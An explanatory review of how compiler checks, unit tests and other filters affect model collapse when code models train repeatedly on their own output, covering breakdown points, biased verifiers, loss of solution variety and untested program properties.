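# Filtering model-written code by compilers and tests: does it stop errors from building up when models train on their own output?

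## Self-training on model-written code and what a filter does

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code to write programs on request. People used to write nearly all of that code, but earlier models now supply a growing share, so each new model learns partly from its predecessors' output, including their bugs. Developers often run this output through a compiler or a set of tests and train only on what passes. Researchers don't yet know how far this filtering keeps models from getting worse over many rounds of training, or what happens to the features of a program that no test measures.

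Model-written code gets into training data by two routes. In the first, which is deliberate, a developer asks a strong model for thousands of programming exercises with solutions and trains a smaller model on them. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, call this strong-to-small arrangement typical for synthetic text in general. They point out that the strongest model has no stronger teacher, which leads naturally to training it on its own output.

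Model-written code can also enter training data through public repositories, without anyone planning it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes how a programmer uploads a model's code to GitHub, which is then included in the next training corpus. Human review of each change used to interrupt this process, but AI tools now produce code faster than people can review it, and other AI tools do a growing part of the reviewing. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code with some independence) in between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of 21 February 2026. Among the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, the share of saved changes attributable to AI, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained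 a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 28% of the code from the most experienced developers and 41% of the code from newcomers to GitHub. These figures measure different things, and none of them gives the model-written share of an actual training corpus. Counts of agent traces also miss functions pasted in from a chat window, and classifiers make mistakes.

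### One round of the loop

Take a small task: write a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The developer gives the model this task and samples ten programs. Sampling involves chance, so the ten differ. Suppose that six of them call Python's built-in function for the maximum (program A) and two go through the list with a loop (program B):

```python
def largest(numbers):      # program A
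    return max(numbers)

def largest(numbers):      # program B
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The last two (program C) use the same loop, except that `best` starts at 0. Program C works on most lists, but on the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

The developer then applies a filter, the rule that decides which generated programs enter the training data. Here the filter consists of two unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on a given input and compare the result with the right answer. The list 3, 9, 4 should give 9, and the list −5, −2 should give −2. Both copies of program C fail the second test, so the developer discards them, leaving eight programs.

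Training then adjusts the next model to assign a higher probability to those eight programs, among which A appears six times and B twice. The new model writes another ten programs, and the process repeats. One pass through generation, selection and training is called a round, and the repeated rounds form a self-training loop. Real loops cover many tasks at once. Song and colleagues ran five rounds and selected 5,000 programs in each.

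### What counts as collapse

Without the filter, two of the ten programs that the next model imitates are wrong. Error amplification is the growth of a model's mistakes from round to round because each model learns from the last one's mistakes. Copying alone would not cause this growth, since a model that reproduced the ten programs in exactly their old proportions would still write program C a fifth of the time. Errors grow because each round adds new ones to those it inherited. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) names three sources of new error. The sample is finite, so rare items can drop out by chance. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, however much of it there is. The training procedure may also settle on an imperfect fit when a better one exists.

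Model collapse is the wider term for a lasting fall in quality or variety when developers repeatedly train models on model output. Shumailov and colleagues describe an early stage, when the model loses rare cases (the "tails" of the distribution), and a late stage, when its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

Researchers do not agree on a precise definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. One counts any rise in error on real data as collapse, while another requires error that grows without limit. Others concern shrinking variance or the disappearance of rare cases. The choice of definition can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, a standard measure of distance from real images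 doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team counted this as collapse, and another cited the same plot as evidence against it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, also note that the field has no widely accepted formal definition.

From here on, a loop counts as collapsing if the model solves fewer tasks after some number of rounds than it did before the first, or if its programs lose variety, meaning that they grow more alike or rarer kinds of solution disappear. The first criterion is close to the strict definition in Schaeffer and colleagues' list, with the starting model as the baseline. Their analysis also gives a reason to keep the two criteria separate. When one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous bell curve, the spread shrinks towards zero and the distance from the original grows without limit.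 The distance grows because the average wanders at random, not because the spread shrinks.

### The founding results, and the reply

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on the output of earlier generators. Without enough fresh real images in each round, quality or variety declined within a few generations. When they biased the sampling towards high-quality images, which is similar to filtering out the bad ones, quality held up but variety fell faster.

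Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small text model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and then on its own continuations of them. Later generations of the model predicted real text less well and began to produce sentences that the first model would never have written. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) reports the early experiment closest to code. It used logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can evaluate with certainty. Briesch and colleagues started with 10,000 true expressions and trained a small model from scratch in each of 50 generations. The first model's output contained around 20% fewer true expressions than the original data. In the loop that used only synthetic data, this share then recovered,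 and by the sixth generation every expression was true. But variety fell, and by generation 39 the model had collapsed to a single point. The experiment measured correctness but did not select for it, so the share of correct output can rise during collapse even without a filter.

There has been less research on code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a run of ten generations in which each code model trained on the previous model's output. Errors accumulated, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) varied more and more. The decline can be small in larger models of ordinary text. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds on text that the models had generated without a prompt. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger.

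The main reply to the early results concerns what happens to the old data. Many of those experiments threw it away after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, where each round's synthetic data joins the original data and everything generated since. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression. Each round fits a linear model to labels that the previous model generated, with fresh noise added. Let σ² be the variance of that noise, d the number of input dimensions and T the number of data points per round. After n rounds the expected error on real data is

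$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right).$$

The error grows without limit if each round's synthetic data replaces the old data, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value if the new data is added to the old. In the second case, the noise from round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the data, and the error depends on the square of that fraction. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times its starting value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Data volume alone does not explain the gap, because replacing the old data with an ever larger, purely synthetic set still lets the error grow without limit, though only logarithmically.

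Their experiments mostly supported this. Small language models trained on accumulated data did as well as the first model or better, while those trained on replaced data got worse. But the "real" data in that experiment was TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not by people. In the image experiment, the loop that accumulated data still lost some variety, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The theorem is also weaker than the word "avoids" in the paper's abstract might suggest. The error is bounded, but it levels off 64% above its starting value. The resulting model is therefore worse than the starting model, which counts as collapse by the first test. Gerstgrasser and colleagues established that keeping the original data limits the damage.

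### What filters check

Code is easier to filter than stories or faces because a machine can check much of it. The checks range from lenient to strict, and program C is a convenient example to run through them.

Parsing checks whether the text follows the grammar of the programming language. Compiling translates the program into a form that the machine can execute. In Python this adds little to parsing, whereas a compiler for a language such as Java or Rust also rejects programs that mix up types of data. A compile check tests only whether a program is well formed. The developer can also run the program to see whether it stops with an error, which exposes mistakes such as a call to a function that does not exist. Program C passes all three checks.

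Unit tests are the first filter that checks whether a program does its task. Program C fails them, but only because someone included a test with negative numbers. If the list 3, 9, 4 were the only test, Program C would pass, and a wrong program would enter the training data. A filter's false accept rate is the share of wrong programs it lets through. Its false reject rate is the share of correct programs it throws away, perhaps because a test contains an error or a time limit is too tight. The strictest filter is formal proof. The developer writes a mathematical specification (the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger), and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every possible input, so Program C would be rejected.

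The higher steps are harder to apply. A parser needs only the program, tests need someone who knows the right answers, and a proof needs a complete specification, which nobody has written for most everyday software. Even a proof covers only what the specification mentions. Programs A and B both satisfy the specification above, and no step on the ladder checks whether a program uses a built-in function or a loop. That choice is an untested property, a feature that the filter does not measure. Security weaknesses and the choice of library can also be untested properties.

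Filters also differ in where their rule comes from. An external filter does not depend on the model being trained, so a compiler applies the same rule in round five as in round one, however bad the code has become. A self-review filter uses the model's own scores to judge its code. Song and colleagues describe two of these. One keeps the quarter of candidates that the model finds most predictable. The other asks the model to rate each program and keeps the quarter for which "good" most outweighs "bad". A fixed test suite is external even if the model wrote it, but having the model write new tests in every round blurs the distinction, because the rule then changes along with the model.

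Tests also provide the usual measure of code models, pass@k, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, and it suits the first test of collapse. Larger values of k also reflect how success is spread across tasks. If one model solves each of two tasks half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. A loop that raises pass@1 while pass@10 or pass@100 falls is therefore losing some of its range. Pass@k doesn't measure variety that makes no difference to passing, so a model that writes only program A scores the same as one that alternates between A and B.

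### How a filter changes the shares

The effect of any such filter fits into one formula, here in the notation of Song and colleagues with the round number left out. Let x be the task and c a candidate program. The model writes c with probability p(c|x), and the filter accepts it with probability r(x,c). The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c').$$

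Z is the total share that the filter accepts, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to one. For the three programs above and the two unit tests:

| Program | Share before (p) | Chance of acceptance (r) | p × r | Share after (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, built-in function | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B, loop | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| C, loop from zero | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.8. The filter removes the wrong program and divides its share between A and B in proportion to their original shares, so A is still three times as common as B. In general, Z cancels in the ratio q(A)/q(B), and if the two values of r are equal they cancel too, leaving p(A)/p(B). A filter therefore changes the balance only between programs that it accepts at different rates. If a compile check replaced the tests, all three programs would have r = 1 and their shares would not change.

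Suppose each new model learns q perfectly. Programs that are less likely to be accepted then lose share to the others in every round. If a weak set of tests let program C through half the time, its share relative to A would fall from a third to a sixth, then to a twelfth, and eventually to almost nothing. The ratio of A to B would stay the same. But real training uses finite samples, so that ratio can change by chance. If the next model trains on eight accepted programs, the probability that all eight are copies of A is 0.75 to the eighth power, about 10%. A model that can write only what it has seen would then never produce B again. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in this idealised case the training loop must end with only one item left, and that each item's chance of being that one equals its original share, which is three in four for A. A real code model retains other loops from its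 earlier training and may still write B now and then. But the filter doesn't help restore B, because among programs with equal r the training loop behaves as if there were no filter.

The same cancellation explains how a self-review filter can stop working. If the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, that score appears in both p × r and Z and cancels, leaving q = p. Song and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp regime and prove that training is then the same as training on unfiltered output. A compile check also has no effect on a model whose programs all compile, but the compiler would start rejecting programs again if the model got worse. A self-review filter might not, because it may have drifted along with the model.

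The methods above train a model to imitate accepted samples. Reinforcement learning instead uses test results as a reward and changes the model to raise its expected reward. In common versions, training makes a program more probable if it scores above the average for its task and less probable if it scores below. The model can therefore learn from failed programs, which filtering discards. Yi and colleagues point out that reward maximisation defines a good model by the chosen reward, so it need not lead back to the distribution that the real data came from. Filtering followed by imitation shifts the model less, because it keeps the model's own proportions among the programs that pass. Both methods still depend on the same tests, so a wrong program that passes them earns full reward in reinforcement learning and enters the training data under filtering.

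## What theory predicts for imperfect filters and untested properties

Programs that pass a set of tests can still be good enough to train on even if the tests let some wrong ones through. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a filter has to be. Their result uses the generator's error rate p, which is the share of generated examples that are wrong; the chance φ that the filter keeps a correct example (one minus the false reject rate); and the chance ψ that it keeps a wrong one (the false accept rate).

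### The breakdown point

Of everything the model generates, the filter keeps a fraction (1 − p)φ that is correct and a fraction pψ that is wrong. The two are equal when p reaches

$$p^*=\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}.$$

Feng and colleagues call this value the breakdown point, and correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the kept data only below it. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is one half. With a perfect filter, ψ is 0 and the breakdown point is 1. This point depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ, so a filter that keeps 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has the same breakdown point as one that keeps 9.5% and 2%, though with the second filter the developer has to generate ten times as many programs to keep the same number.

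For φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.20, p* is about 0.83. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs and 70% are wrong. The filter keeps 285 of the 300 correct programs and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. The model's error rate is below the breakdown point, yet about 33% of the kept data is still wrong.

According to the theorem, a model trained on such data would still be right every time, because the theorem is about a much simpler task than programming. Each example is a point belonging to one of two classes, the generator supplies the labels (some of them wrong), and a linear classifier learns from the labels that survive the filter. Given unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one on every point if p is below p*, and on no points if p is above it. This happens because wrong labels pull the dividing line in exactly the opposite direction to correct ones, so whichever kind is more common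 after filtering determines every prediction.

Two-class classification is only a loose analogy for writing programs, because a program can be wrong in many ways. The 140 wrong programs might all have different bugs or all share one. If the bugs are all different, a correct solution can be the most common answer even when most of the kept programs are wrong. A single shared bug, however, can outnumber correct solutions on the tasks where it occurs, even if it is rare overall. Code models also sample from possible answers, whereas a classifier gives the majority answer, so a model that faithfully imitated the 425 kept programs would write a wrong program about a third of the time.

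Feng and colleagues also tried a task in which the model writes out its answer. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The model's first choice was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced fifty candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model ranked highest was right for only 19.2%. The model's own scores often failed to pick out a correct answer when there was one among the candidates.

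They then trained new models on up to 10 million of these answers. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the old one despite having fifty times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tested weaker filters that kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the old one when p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping 54% of the wrong answers.

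Feng and colleagues take this as support for the theorem, since they describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate. But an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. At that rate, the kept data at the turning point held roughly two wrong answers for every correct one. Improvement therefore seems to have started well before most of the kept answers were correct, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues vary in many ways and don't reinforce each other. Filters with a higher p* produced better models, but the exact threshold from the two-class case did not hold here.

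A better model is not necessarily a better filter. In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, write news summaries, and compared several ways of choosing which ones to train on. Choosing with Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by Llama-2's own scores produced a model that beat the original. The measured values of p* matched this order. Feng and colleagues attribute the success of self-selection to the articles, many of which were not in the generator's training data and so added new information.

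### From one round to many

These experiments covered a single round. If each new model reproduced the kept data exactly and φ and ψ stayed at 0.95 and 0.20, the share of wrong programs would fall from 70% to 33% after one round, 9% after two and 2% after three.

Now suppose instead that the tests accept 20% of wrong programs because they always miss one kind of bug, which accounts for a fifth of the wrong programs, and catch every other kind. After the first round, 33% of the kept data is wrong, as before. But all the remaining wrong programs now contain the bug that the tests miss. In later rounds the tests accept all of these programs while still rejecting 5% of correct ones, so the wrong share rises to about 38% after the fifth round. An average false accept rate is therefore of little use for predicting the long run unless one also knows whether the same mistakes get through each time.

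Yi and colleagues analysed repeated rounds with a filter that makes systematic mistakes. They point out that earlier analyses had assumed either a perfect verifier (their word for the filter) or errors of a very regular kind, such as Feng's randomly flipped labels. In their own model, the task is linear regression, which means estimating an unknown list of coefficients θ*. The verifier has a rough idea of θ*, in the form of a centre θ_c and a radius r within which the true value lies. It accepts a synthetic data point (x, y) if

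$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

where σ_c allows for noise. In other words, it accepts points that lie close enough to its own prediction. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

In a single round, the filter removes synthetic points that are far off, which reduces the variance of the next estimate (how much it varies from sample to sample). But it also pulls the estimate towards θ_c, which adds bias. If the first model had little real data, its variance is large and filtering is likely to help on balance. The size of the effect changes smoothly with the verifier's bias, without the sudden jump in Feng's theorem.

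Over many rounds, the filter pulls the estimate toward θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". They proved that the estimate converges to θ_c as the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, so it reaches the truth only if θ_c equals θ*. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. Without a filter, nothing pulls the estimate toward a particular value, so extra data can limit the accumulated noise but can't correct the original error.

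For example, suppose the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 6, and each round moves the estimate halfway towards the verifier's centre.

| Verifier's centre | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run | Final error (4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unbiased) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 (mild bias) | 6 | 8.5 | 9.75 | 10.38 | 10.69 | 11 | 1 |
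| 15 (strong bias) | 6 | 10.5 | 12.75 | 13.88 | 14.44 | 15 | 5 |

These rows correspond to the three regimes that Yi and colleagues describe. With an unbiased verifier, the model improves steadily. With a mildly biased one, which they consider the most realistic case, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets somewhat worse. A strongly biased verifier eventually leaves the model worse than it started. Even in the last row, the error drops from 4 to 0.5 in the first round, so early improvement is weak evidence about how the model will perform by the tenth round.

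Their main experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 of them, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round they kept the 10% of images of each digit that a second network, the verifier, scored as most realistic. They measured quality by FID, a distance from real images (lower is better). With the strongest verifier, FID fell quickly and reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, against 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, quality degraded severely, and with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed.

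The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images. The generator that started from 500 therefore learned indirectly from the other 59,500, through the verifier's choices. A test suite plays a similar role for code, because it contains someone's knowledge of the right answers. The MNIST result is good evidence that a filter can pass on knowledge, but it isn't evidence that a model can improve without an outside source of knowledge.

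Yi and colleagues' theory assumes a single true set of coefficients, and they note that natural language may have no single "true model". The theory also reduces quality and variety to one distance. They have not extended the proof to neural networks, though a language-model experiment with 15 rounds of news summaries followed the predicted pattern of early gains and a plateau. Code also differs from the theory's setting because a task usually has many correct programs and a set of tests accepts all of them equally, so the loop has no central program to converge to.

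### When a stricter filter does not help

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that a stricter filter is not always better, even when its verdicts are accurate. The paper also studies linear regression, but with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold δ. The model adds random noise of size σ̃ to its answers. The size of this noise plays a role like temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's choices are.

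What matters is how δ and σ̃ compare with the model's original error. Sheen and Zhou distinguish four regimes:

- If the threshold is larger than the original error, filtering still helps as long as the noise is larger than the threshold.
- If the threshold is below the original error and the noise is above it, filtering works best. Some noisy answers land near the truth by luck, and the filter picks them out.
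- If the noise is smaller than the original error but larger than the threshold, a good answer to a question that the model gets badly wrong is rare. The filter mostly keeps questions that the model already answers well.
- If the noise is smaller than the threshold, and the threshold smaller than the original error, tightening the filter brings almost no improvement.

For code, this suggests that filtering by tests helps little when a model writes nearly the same program every time for a given problem. Its programs pass only on problems it could already solve, so the filtered data contains no solutions to the problems it gets wrong.

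A stricter filter also leaves less data to train on. When Sheen and Zhou let training update only some of the model's coefficients, as developers often do to save computing power, the error could first fall and then rise as the threshold tightened. In an experiment on real data, a model scored how similar two sentences were, and it also did best at an intermediate threshold. Noise in the human scores used as the standard may have contributed to that result.

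Their result for repeated rounds is more encouraging. If training updates all the coefficients, the threshold is small enough relative to the noise, and enough samples survive, the original error shrinks by a factor of at least 9/(2(δ/σ̃)⁴) per round. Halving the threshold multiplies this minimum factor by sixteen. A small sampling error remains no matter how many rounds are run. This is consistent with Yi's unbiased case, because the verifier in this model compares samples with the truth.

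### What happens to variety

Many filters rank outputs instead of passing or failing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and some training collections consist of the enlarged pictures. In the paper's mathematical model, each of K candidates has a reward r(x), and the user picks it with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}. When K is very large, the distribution of picked outputs is given by the earlier reweighting formula, with e^{r(x)} in place of the chance of acceptance.

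Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected value of e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the reward for output x, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^{r(x)}. The gain is largest while outputs still differ in reward and stops when they no longer do. If the model trains only on selected output, the variance of the reward tends to zero and only the outputs with the highest reward remain. The researchers warn that a model trained this way on a curated web would lose diversity.

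But under the theorem, the final distribution is the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the top reward and rescaled to add up to one, so the relative proportions of those outputs don't change. With a pass/fail test, every passing program has the top reward, so the mix of passing programs stays the same, as it did for programs A and B. With a graded filter, if a feature raises the reward even slightly, programs without it eventually disappear.

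An experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows that a filter can select for something it was not meant to measure. In each round, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they favoured images that looked like aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate. They then favoured images that a classifier was confident about, whichever class it chose. The class shares still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. To avoid a similar problem, Yi and colleagues selected images separately within each digit, since the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the kept images.

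Real data counteracted the drift. When two thirds of the training data was real images, the class shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same shift towards aeroplanes, and finds that a limited amount of real data was not enough protection when someone deliberately manipulated the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the preferences change along with the model, so the standard for selection can also change.

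### An untested property on one task

The same reasoning gives a prediction for untested properties of code. What follows is an illustration, not a measurement. Take one task and one untested property, such as the use of a particular library. Let s be the share of the model's programs that have the property, a the pass rate of programs with it, and b the pass rate of programs without it. After filtering, the odds of the property (the share with it divided by the share without it) are

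$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the next model learns this mix exactly and the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds by a/b. For example, if 40% of programs have the property at the start, the initial odds are 0.67.

| Pass rates (with, without) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
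| 0.60, 0.50 | 40% | 44% | 49% | 54% | 58% | 62% |

The filter doesn't change how common the property is if programs with and without it pass equally often. If programs with the property pass modestly more often, they go from a minority to a clear majority in five rounds, and would reach about 80% after ten. This happens whether or not the property is desirable, so if programs that skip a security check pass more often because they are simpler, their share grows.

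The second row assumes that the gap in pass rates persists. In the earlier example of finding the largest number, one round of filtering cut the share of programs with a loop from 40% to 25%, because half of the programs with a loop contained a bug. But if the next model copied the surviving programs exactly, none of its loops would contain the bug, every program would pass, and the share would stay at 25%.

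A real code model probably falls somewhere between these cases, because it picks up general habits and makes new mistakes in each round. As it improves, both pass rates approach 100%, so the gap between them must shrink. With pass rates of 0.96 and 0.95, five rounds would raise the property's share only from 40% to 41%. Selection should therefore be strongest on hard tasks and in early rounds.

Adding original data in each round also limits the growth. Suppose two thirds of every training set is original code in which 40% of programs have the property, and the pass rates are again 0.60 and 0.50. The share of programs with the property then levels off at about 42%. Original data keeps the property near its starting level, which helps if that level was acceptable but does not remove a weakness that was already common.

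This calculation applies within one task. Over a whole dataset, the share of programs with the property can change even if programs with and without it pass equally often within every task, because easy tasks contribute more passing programs. Suppose 60% of programs have the property on an easy task with a pass rate of 0.9, and 20% have it on a hard task with a pass rate of 0.3. With equal numbers of attempts, the overall share is 40% before filtering and 50% after. Sheen and Zhou found this bias towards already solved questions. A developer can counter it by keeping the same number of programs for each task.

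### Drift and sharpening

Two other mechanisms can change an untested property without any difference in pass rates. One is the chance variation in small samples described earlier, which population geneticists call drift. Drift doesn't change the expected share of solutions with the property, but it reduces variety. If k solutions are kept per round, the probability that two randomly chosen solutions differ in the property is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/k each round. After five rounds, 24% of the original probability remains for k = 4, and 95% for k = 100.

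Drift therefore matters most for single tasks. If a thousand unrelated tasks all start at 40%, drift might leave about 400 where every solution has the property and 600 where none does, but the overall share would still be close to 40%. If the property is a general habit of the model, the size of the drift depends on the total number of programs kept across all tasks. Song and colleagues selected 5,000 programs per round. If those programs were independent, chance would typically move a 40% share by about 0.7 percentage points per round, or 1.5 points over five rounds. A shift of twenty points in such an experiment would need an explanation other than chance.

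The other mechanism is sharpening, in which sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a language model pick its most likely options more often than its own probabilities imply. With two options, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1.25. The effect compounds if each new model trains on the previous one's samples and is itself sampled at 0.8. An option that starts at 60% then reaches about 77% after five rounds, even without a filter. Always taking the most likely option would bring it to 100% in the first round. These figures fit a single choice, such as which library to import, better than a whole program, because the temperature applies to one fragment of text at a time.

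Reinforcement learning can produce a similar effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which every correct answer earns the same reward. Even though the rewards are equal, the model learns only from answers it samples, so a solution with a small early lead appears more often, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. Once a solution becomes rare, the model rarely samples it, so the loss is hard to reverse.

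They built a benchmark of tasks with many correct answers and measured how often two correct answers to the same question differed. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this rate fell during training in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After one common training method, it did so for as few as 22. To counter this, they stored one example of each correct solution and trained on all of them equally often, which raised accuracy and variety.

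*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also found that correct answers were less varied after standard reinforcement learning than before it, on six mathematics benchmarks. Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to neural networks, in which learning one thing can disturb another, and argues that reinforcement learning need not have this problem if each option has its own entry in a table. d'Aliberti and colleagues derive the winner-takes-all effect from the sampling process itself. These studies concern single training runs with many small updates, so they are only indirect evidence about loops that generate, filter and retrain from scratch.

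Detecting any of this requires separating a loss of variety from ordinary learning. A model also becomes less varied when it stops writing wrong programs, which is not a problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore counts only correct solutions and defines their effective number as exp(H), where H is the entropy of their shares. This is the number of equally common solutions that would give the same variety. If 75% of correct programs use the built-in function and 25% use a loop, the effective number is about 1.75. Removing the buggy third program doesn't change it, but a shift to 90% and 10% would lower it to about 1.4.

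### Possible outcomes for an untested property

An untested property can persist at its starting level, grow or shrink through selection, or change through drift or sharpening. An experiment can distinguish these cases because they respond differently to repetition and to changes in the loop.

| Outcome | Share of programs with the property | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stays near its starting level | Pass rates are equal with and without the property |
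| Selection | Moves towards the option that passes more often, in the same direction in repeated runs | The change disappears without the filter |
| Drift | Rises in some runs and falls in others | The change shrinks when the developer keeps more solutions |
| Sharpening | The more common option grows in nearly every run | The change continues without the filter and depends on the sampling temperature |

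To make these comparisons, researchers need to record the property and the pass rates of programs with and without it in every round, and run an unfiltered loop as a control. An experiment that reports only how many tasks the final model solves doesn't provide the data for these comparisons.

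## Loops filtered by running tests

Filtering by tests requires someone to write the tests. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai avoided this by having a model write exercises that include their own check. Their models were far weaker than current ones, but the paper already compared checked with unchecked training data.

### Puzzles with a built-in check

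Each exercise is a programming puzzle: a Python function `f` that takes a proposed answer and returns True if the answer is right. A solution is a second function, `g`, that produces such an answer. One of the model-written puzzles asks for a number c such that c + 50,000 = 174,653:

```python
def f(c: int):                      # the puzzle
    return c + 50000 == 174653

# a solution that the interpreter accepts
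def g():
    return 174653 - 50000
```

The Python interpreter runs `f` on the output of `g` and accepts the pair if the result is True within one second. The interpreter checks harder puzzles the same way, including one that asks for a palindrome containing exactly 4,600 copies of each of three given strings. Since `f` is the complete statement of the task, a wrong answer can't pass the way program C passed a weak test. But the model also wrote `f`, and the interpreter can't check whether a puzzle makes sense. Some of the model's puzzles were confused, such as one that used the name "side" for the perimeter of a triangle.

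In each round, the model saw a random selection from 155 existing puzzles, without solutions, and wrote new ones in the same style. Haluptzok and colleagues discarded about half of these because they were duplicates, did not parse or had trivial answers such as a small whole number. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the interpreter checked them. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest if there were more, so the filter selected for brevity as well as correctness. Finally, they trained the model on the accepted pairs of puzzles and solutions.

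They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open language model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Codex, a much larger model from OpenAI that they could not retrain, also wrote a million pairs. The test was pass@100 on 228 other puzzles, with these results for the largest GPT-Neo model:

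| Training data | Pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5% |
| Checked pairs from the 125-million model | 15.4% |
| Checked pairs from the 1.3-billion model | 18.9% |
| Checked pairs from the model itself | 20.6% |
| Unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| Checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

Unchecked pairs from Codex raised the score by 14 points, and the same number of checked pairs raised it by 31. Correct answers probably account for much of the difference, but the check also removed every puzzle that Codex failed to solve. The remaining puzzles were shorter and presumably easier.

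Training on checked pairs from the model itself raised the score about as much as training on unchecked pairs from the far stronger Codex. Even pairs from a model twenty times smaller doubled the score, which suggests that the interpreter's checks added information by separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of this gain may have come from practice with the puzzle format.

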